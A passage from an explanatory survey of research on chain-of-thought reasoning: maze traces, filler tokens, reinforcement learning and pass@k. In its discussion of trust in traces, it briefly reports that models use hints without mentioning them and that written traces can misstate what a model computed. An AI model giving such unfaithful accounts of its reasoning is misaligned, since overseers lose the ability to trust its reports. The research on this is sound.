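where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The algorithm keeps an *open list* of cells that it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, *closes* it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. It stops when it closes the goal.

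In this small maze, the first coordinate counts columns from the left and the second counts rows from the bottom.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 2** | free | wall | goal |
| **Row 1** | start | wall | free |
| **Row 0** | free | free | free |

| Cell closed | Cells added, with *g* + *h* |
|---|---|
| (0,1), the start | (0,2): 1 + 2 = 3; (0,0): 1 + 4 = 5 |
| (0,2) | none |
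| (0,0) | (1,0): 2 + 3 = 5 |
| (1,0) | (2,0): 3 + 2 = 5 |
| (2,0) | (2,1): 4 + 1 = 5 |
| (2,1) | (2,2): 5 + 0 = 5 |
| (2,2), the goal | – |

The cell above the start is closer to the goal, so A* explores it first, but it is a dead end. The search then continues from the cell below the start and finds the path: down, right, right, up, up.

The trace is a series of text entries such as "create 0 2 c1 c2" and "close 0 2 c1 c2", where the last two numbers are *g* and *h*. It doesn't contain the open list itself, so a model that really runs A* has to reconstruct the list from earlier entries, much as a transformer simulating a Turing machine reconstructs the tape.

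### Correct traces, swapped traces and no traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. For some models, the training data contained only mazes and their correct paths. For others, it also included the correct A* trace before each path. A third set trained on *swapped* traces, where each maze kept its correct path but had the trace of an unrelated maze with a different start and goal.

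Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, either mazes with no loops or mazes with randomly placed walls. The researchers also tested the models on loop-free mazes with long corridors and on open, cave-like mazes. The table shows how often the models found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | none | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
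| Loop-free | correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting parameters, and with a different shuffling of the traces, gave similar results.

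Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced a valid path after an invalid trace. This happened in about 2% of correct answers on familiar loop-free mazes and 19% on random-wall mazes. In a separate test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then gave it mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved only 16% of them, and nearly half of those solutions followed an invalid trace.

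Reinforcement learning on correct paths widened the gap between accuracy and trace validity. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from 56% to 89% accuracy on that type of maze, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

These figures need care because the checker rejects a whole trace for one malformed or illegal entry, even though the rest of the trace could still hold most of the information the model needs. Correct traces may also hinder models on unfamiliar mazes. Across the five test sets, about a third of the traces from models trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4–10% for models trained on swapped ones, and many responses reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a valid path. Swapped traces may therefore do better partly because they are easier to finish.

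Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data. Accuracy was lower with the mixtures than with only correct or only swapped traces, so they suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture can't distinguish its reliable traces from its unreliable ones.

### Where swapped traces stop helping

The low score of the models trained without traces makes any text before the answer look valuable. That score did not hold up in a larger, pretrained model. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, answers alone were enough for 99.7% on that type:

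| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers consider this largely consistent with their other results, because swapped traces greatly improved on the 1.3% that the model scored on loop-free mazes before fine-tuning. But training on answers alone is the fairer comparison, and swapped traces did no better than that. Correct traces did clearly better on long corridors, where every correct answer also had a valid trace, but they did not help in caves.

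The best evidence on when content matters comes from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. It uses word problems generated by a program, with an exact record of which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic is modulo 23. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), and a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, so 21. Each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, for a total of 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which is 14 modulo 23.

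They trained models the size of GPT-2 on problems with up to 15 such operations. Some were trained on traces with part of the text scrambled, and others on traces from unrelated problems.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
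| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The models with swapped traces averaged 82%, but their accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations and only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond the training range, they did about as well as a program that always answers 0, which scores 15%. A model can apparently do a short calculation internally whatever it writes, but it has to write the correct intermediate results for a long one.

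A failed check can mean little. None of the traces from the model trained on lightly scrambled text passed, yet it was as accurate as the model trained on clean text, presumably because most of the useful numbers survived. Puduppully and colleagues also found that, for the model trained on correct traces, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems had invalid traces. More than half of these traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which the checker counts as an error even when the wrong quantity has the same value as the right one.

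### Dots that add pairs

Swapped traces still look like reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, went further and replaced the steps with identical dots. Their main task, 3SUM, gives a list of items made of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries:

*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod 10), with *i*, *j* and *k* all different.

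For the items 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes. In the last three, the first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, so both totals end in 0.

Twelve items make 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. A transformer can use the dots as places to work on the pairs:

1. In one layer, each dot attends to two items and computes their sum.
2. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third item cancels that sum.
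3. The answer position looks for any dot that found a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. With twelve items of three digits, the version with dots got 100% right. The version without dots got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many passes through the data. With six items, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

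Dots work here because the computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at another. They add only parallel work, so a transformer with polynomially many dots stays within TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the converse, that transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) obtains the same class for transformers that compute with logarithmic precision. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how to combine filler with repeated layers, which supply the serial steps that filler lacks.

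Learning to use the dots was harder than the construction suggests. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The model succeeded when half of its training examples included the sums of all the pairs, a calculation that dots can imitate. The researchers also tried written solutions that check one digit at a time and continue only with triples that pass, so that later steps depend on earlier results. With these solutions, the model failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Steps in ordinary chains of thought often depend on earlier results too, so Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

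### Recent models that gain from filler

Tests on commercial models had matched that expectation. Wei and colleagues saw no benefit from dots in 2022, and neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 gained from filler in 2023. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that this had changed. The models had to answer immediately after a prompt that either followed the problem with ascending numbers ("1 2 3 …") or repeated the problem several times. The table shows accuracy on generated arithmetic with five to seven nested operations.

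| Model | Problem once | Plus counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Repeating the problem was generally the more reliable of the two. A language model processes each word using only the text up to that point, so in the first copy it processes the start of the problem without access to the end. Throughout the second copy, it has access to the whole problem.

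On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with either method. A reader suggested that the prompt might have encouraged the model to try harder. Greenblatt then told the model it would get filler but supplied none, and accuracy was 45.8%, so the gain did require the extra tokens. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" did not change the gain.

The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Length doesn't explain this difference, since counting to 3,000 helped no more than counting to 300. Greenblatt also notes that the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and that filler might help only with that part.

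Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for the hidden computation in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task the prompt defines *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, among other equations, and asks for 3*da* − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31% to 61%, although the model had gained almost nothing from it on Greenblatt's arithmetic.

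Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values by applying the model's final scoring step to vectors from earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. They followed the same layer order when the model was given dots, but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to give one forward pass more space, while writing starts a new calculation from each result. The researchers caution that this comparison covers a single task and is mainly visual.

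They also copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. The answer changed in 35% of pairs, so it depends partly on those activations, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6%.

Not all of the benefit comes from such computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the fillers that did most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. Without examples, some of the gain remained even when the researchers prevented the filler from attending to the problem. The model couldn't have used that filler to work on the problem, so the filler must help in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Filler can also do harm for superficial reasons. Lists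 of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication to almost 0% because the model stopped giving its answer in the required format.

### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the maze experiments and related work that it is "wishful" to treat intermediate tokens as a record of thinking. They prefer the neutral term *derivational trace*. They argue that we shouldn't infer a sudden realisation when DeepSeek's R1 writes "aha", because the next forward pass differs from the last only in having that one token added to its input. Models learn from human text, so they may reproduce phrases people use while solving problems without using them for the same purpose.

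Kambhampati and colleagues argue for a narrower position than their title suggests. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and do not object to research on how. They also accept that some passages may be interpretable, but consider this accidental and unsafe to rely on. Their practical worry is that traces create false trust. In a study by their group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more willing to accept wrong answers. They want users to rely on checks of the solution instead, and developers to stop making traces look human. As an example of the drawback of human-looking traces, they say that DeepSeek lost some accuracy when it retrained R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, to write readable English.

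Their warning about trust is well supported, including by experiments in which large models use a hint without mentioning it. The maze results are weaker evidence that the content of a trace doesn't matter to the model, because they come mainly from small networks trained from scratch on one task, with traces that a program supplied. Training on swapped traces encourages a model to ignore them, whereas a model rewarded for correct answers can learn to write whatever helps it reach them. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, say that their conclusions are narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter".

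The mazes can also be solved in fewer serial steps than a long A* trace contains. The loop-free ones are built on a lattice of 15 by 15 points. A network could cover all 225 points in eight rounds by merging neighbouring stretches in parallel, as the state-tracking models do with shuffles. Nobody has shown that the swapped-trace models solve the mazes in parallel.

### What meaningless text can't do

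A trace that has nothing to do with the problem is filler, even if it looks like reasoning, so it has the same limits as dots. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed transformer could use such text to compose arbitrarily long lists of five-object shuffles. Pfau and colleagues also give the examples of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected and evaluating nested logical formulas. Running an arbitrary program for many steps is subject to the same limit. A model that solves long enough instances of these problems must be passing intermediate results through its text.

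Those results don't have to be in a form that people can follow. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as carriers of state between forward passes, separately from what they mean as English. Experiments on ordinary traces fit this view well. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in the steps and concluded that the steps mainly store intermediate results. When multiplying five-digit numbers, a model could even store each result in a single special token that means nothing to a reader. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) stripped all natural language from reasoning models' chains and put the lines in arbitrary order, and accuracy was still 83%. The parts the model needed were the numbers and the explicit answer. Because these chains could already contain the answer, the test partly measures how well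 a model finds it there.

Edited traces are also imperfect evidence because the model would not have written them. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), which concludes that content matters and length doesn't, checked this for 335 traces rewritten to be wordier. The model rejected the first token of every rewrite.

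## What reinforcement learning adds to step-by-step reasoning

The maze models learned from traces that a program had written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from traces it writes itself. This training clearly makes models better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what the models learn. The models may learn to compute each step more accurately, or to choose better among steps they could already compute. A related dispute is whether the training creates any new ability.

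### Training with checkable rewards

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, as R1-Zero did, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the others less likely. In a common version, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the size of the adjustment for trace *i* depends on its *advantage*,

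*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each successful trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The advantage applies to the whole trace because nobody scores the individual steps, so a useless or mistaken step in a successful trace gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

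Many of the experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. Suppose that the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target is 32, and the player must use every number once. Here is an invented trace:

| What the model writes | What the line does |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out 30. | Makes an attempt and finds that it breaks a rule |
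| This won't work, so start again. | Goes back |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Works backwards from the target and sets a subgoal |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | Calculates |
| 8 × 4 = 32, with all four numbers used. | Checks the result |

The arithmetic here is easy, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the steps. The model has to detect that the first attempt fails and switch to a more promising combination.

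### Habits that come before the training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way. Both started with low scores. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's traces became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

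To find out why, the researchers had another model count four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking after a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, rarely backtracked.

To teach Llama the habits, Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been instructed to use particular habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when all the example traces ended in wrong answers but still showed the habits. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer output alone didn't help. The researchers got a similar improvement by training Llama on mathematical web text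 selected for these habits and rewritten.

Examples with wrong answers can't have taught Llama many correct solutions, so they probably taught it ways to choose the next step. Reinforcement learning then kept the ones that worked in this game. The model trained on examples of all four habits came to check its work and go back more often, and to set subgoals and work backwards less often.

The evidence comes from two small models and mostly from one game, and the counts depend on recognising phrases. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a model can write "let's verify" without verifying anything. A model can also check its work without saying so. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

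### What many attempts reveal

If the habits were already there, perhaps the solutions were too, and the base model just found them less often. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1%, this is 1% for a single attempt and 92% for 256 attempts.

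The model with the higher pass@1 can therefore have the lower pass@*k* when *k* is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. Training has raised its average pass@1 from 3% to 45% but lowered its average pass@256 from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

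| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also gave a base model and a trained version of it many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME. The base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve. *Distillation*, which trains a model on traces written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every *k* they tried.

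Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the successful traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. For the base model, they found at least one valid trace on five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for the trained model, on four of six. Results were similar on programming problems, which provide stronger evidence because code is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

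Even a trace that looks valid can contain errors. Yue and colleagues picked one trace from 2,048 samples as a correct solution by the base model. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it needs 905. The two errors cancel out, and the trace reaches the right answer, 73. Earlier in the trace, the model notices a contradiction and tries another approach, so this base model could already backtrack after a failure.

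The results support the view that short training runs mainly change how often a model uses approaches it could already produce. They are weaker evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance of earning any reward in 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new approach therefore give the model nothing to learn from. More attempts per problem may help. When Yue and colleagues increased them from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better at large *k*, though the base model still overtook it. In a simulation reported in *BroRL* (2025), enough attempts per problem stopped the model from losing solutions it already had.

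### Steering the base model

If training mainly teaches a model when to use each kind of reasoning step, then steering the base model towards the right kind of step at the right time should have much the same effect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they looked for a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of sentence when added to its activations.

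The base model then wrote the solutions while the trained model read along. Where both preferred the same next token, the researchers left the base model alone. Where they differed, the trained model's activations determined a category, and the researchers added the vector for that category to the base model's activations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the model that reinforcement learning had made from it:

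| Test | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Other MATH problems | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49% |

Across four model sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap while affecting only 5–12% of tokens. In tests on two of these models, choosing the categories at random closed 20–28% of the gap, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. For models trained by distillation, steering closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities.

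This is the most direct evidence that training changes the choice of steps, but the base model had help from the trained model. The trained model determined where to intervene and which category to use. The researchers had also fitted the vectors to the trained model's next tokens, which could have given the base model some ability to carry out the steps. The gap between the base and trained models may also partly reflect badly formatted or unfinished answers, since the 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion one, which got 71.5%. On the harder tests, about half of the gap for the largest model remained, and improved steps could account for some of it.

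### Combining known skills

Other researchers think that longer training, or training on different problems, does produce new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model can't solve even in a large number of attempts. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that trained models gained verified solutions to some new problems but lost solutions to more. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn to solve some new problems while the total number it can solve falls.

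With existing benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a model's solution is new, because nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes a letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts quotation marks around every letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into "ab" and then into "«a»«b»".

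The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, with the definitions hidden, and tested the model on combinations of functions it had never combined in training. Accuracy on three nested functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on three nested functions close to zero. So did *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model practises pairs but learns only by copying its own successful traces.

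On hard problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, from 4 percentage points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new ability because they used problems that the base models could already solve given enough attempts.

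Training on pairs also changed the model's errors. Before it, more than half of the responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and many others misread it. Afterwards, the model always treated the problems as combinations of functions, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong. This looks like a change in step choice, with the step function now limiting performance. The skill also carried over to Countdown. After training on strings, a model that could already do the basics of the game improved from about 17% to 35% on problems with three numbers, while one that couldn't do the basics failed completely.

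Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what the model could do before. Llama's pretraining surely included nested function calls in program code. The first stage of the experiment then trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to ignore nesting. Reinforcement learning may therefore have either restored an old skill or created a new one.

There is stronger evidence that models need to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed at problems that needed both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared two kinds of practice with the same training budget. Practice on three-step combinations raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 4.8% to 42.6%, while practice on single functions raised it to only 14.8%. Practising combinations also helps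 outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs for training and tested models on problems made of three parts. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% right, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages over a few attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have caught up if given many more attempts.

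A model's ability to combine steps also depends on the form of the solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during training. Models learned to handle more numbers and some unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* − *d*)). A general search procedure should find both kinds, although it may take longer to find one than the other.

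### Merging two steps into one

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to remove the uncertainty about pretraining. The model's task was to shrink a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw rules applied only one at a time. It then had 256 tokens to solve each problem, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

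Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and later to apply separate rules at the same time. Merged steps started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. The model reused many of the merged steps across problems.

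The reward did not require the steps to be legal, so the model could have learned to take illegal shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning did lead to many of them, but reinforcement learning led to few. The advantages in the earlier example suggest why. If an illegal shortcut appears in one of the two successful traces and five of the six failed ones, its total advantage is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so reinforcement learning discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the shortcut, because it trains only on the successful traces.

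The result clearly shows a change in the step function, since one written step now replaces two or more. It is less clear that the model became able to solve new problems. The pretrained model lacked a shorter method and failed partly because its solutions didn't fit into 256 tokens. With more space, it might have solved the same problems slowly. The change also depended on pretraining, because merged steps became common only in models pretrained on data with several shrinking steps in a row. The same number of shrinking steps scattered through the data was not enough.

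Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems within 16 attempts each, though all were too long for that method. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because the part in brackets is always false. It did this correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, although its training had never required that step, so it had learned more than a list of rewarded strings.

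### Choosing a method and carrying it out

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) came closest to measuring step choice and step function separately. Its problems use arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Each problem lists operations and gives either the starting number or the result, and the model must find the other. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to *x* gives 3, the model can work backwards by subtracting 1 to get 2, then subtracting 3 to get −1, which is the same as 10 in this arithmetic.

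The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to work either way at random. All three solved about 80% of the short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version trained on both methods reached at least 95%, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%.

Most of the improvement came from the model learning which method suited which problem, and a smaller part came from making fewer mistakes once it had chosen the right method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but they trained for at most 1,000 steps and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. Yue and colleagues' run in the table lasted 450 training steps, while the merged steps in the string task took thousands of rounds of training to spread. These counts aren't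 directly comparable because the experiments are so different, but short runs may end before new reasoning steps appear.

Reinforcement learning can also seem to add a new ability when it only makes each step more accurate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it makes new solutions possible by improving the small steps a model can already sometimes do. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. By the *p*ⁿ formula for long procedures, a complete solution succeeds about six times in a million, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time. Pass@1024 rises from nearly zero to nearly 100%, although the plan is the same and the model could already do each step some of the time. A large jump in pass@k therefore doesn't show by itself whether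 the model learned a new method or became more reliable at an old one.

The evidence that reinforcement learning changes which steps a model chooses is strongest for the mathematics and puzzle models, where researchers could add habits before training or trigger them from outside. The evidence that it adds new kinds of steps comes mainly from artificial tasks, where researchers could check every line. None of these experiments used the systems that produced the mathematical proofs of late 2026, and those systems probably had far more training.

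Rewarding only the answer also leaves the written state unchecked. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. In one trace, the model's plan for forcing a win required the opponent to reply on an occupied square. In another, it described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two Os and one empty square. It chose the best possible move both times. These are only two examples, but in both the model must have got the position from the prompt, not from its own description.

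## How much models now do without written steps

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at solving problems when they can write freely. Over the same period, models have become better at answering immediately, so whether a problem needs a chain of thought depends on the model as well as the problem.

### Which questions need the steps

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on chain of thought and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, 95% of the benefit came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

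In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found a similar division in three open models from 2024. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with up to 2,048 tokens for its working and once when told to answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on most tests. GSM8K and MATH are collections of mathematics problems, MMLU and ARC mostly test knowledge, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions. Each cell gives the accuracy without written steps, then with them.

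| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Written steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics and by at most 4.6 on the knowledge tests. In programming, they helped two models but sharply lowered the smallest model's score, which Kurtulush doesn't explain. The version of the programming test without written steps allowed 256 tokens because a function doesn't fit into 32. The models could therefore work out some of the solution while writing the code.

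Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by the number of dependent steps in their solutions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written steps | MATH, direct | MATH, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

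Accuracy hardly depended on the number of steps when models wrote them out, but without written steps it fell steeply on longer problems. On GSM8K, accuracy without written steps stayed level up to three steps and then dropped, as if the network could do only about three. Independent failures at each step would have produced an earlier decline, with a model that got 54% of one-step problems right getting about 29% of two-step problems and 16% of three-step problems. But the decline on MATH was gradual, and the step counts are rough, since they come from the number of calculator operations in a GSM8K solution and the number of equations in a MATH problem. Only 14 GSM8K problems had seven steps or more.

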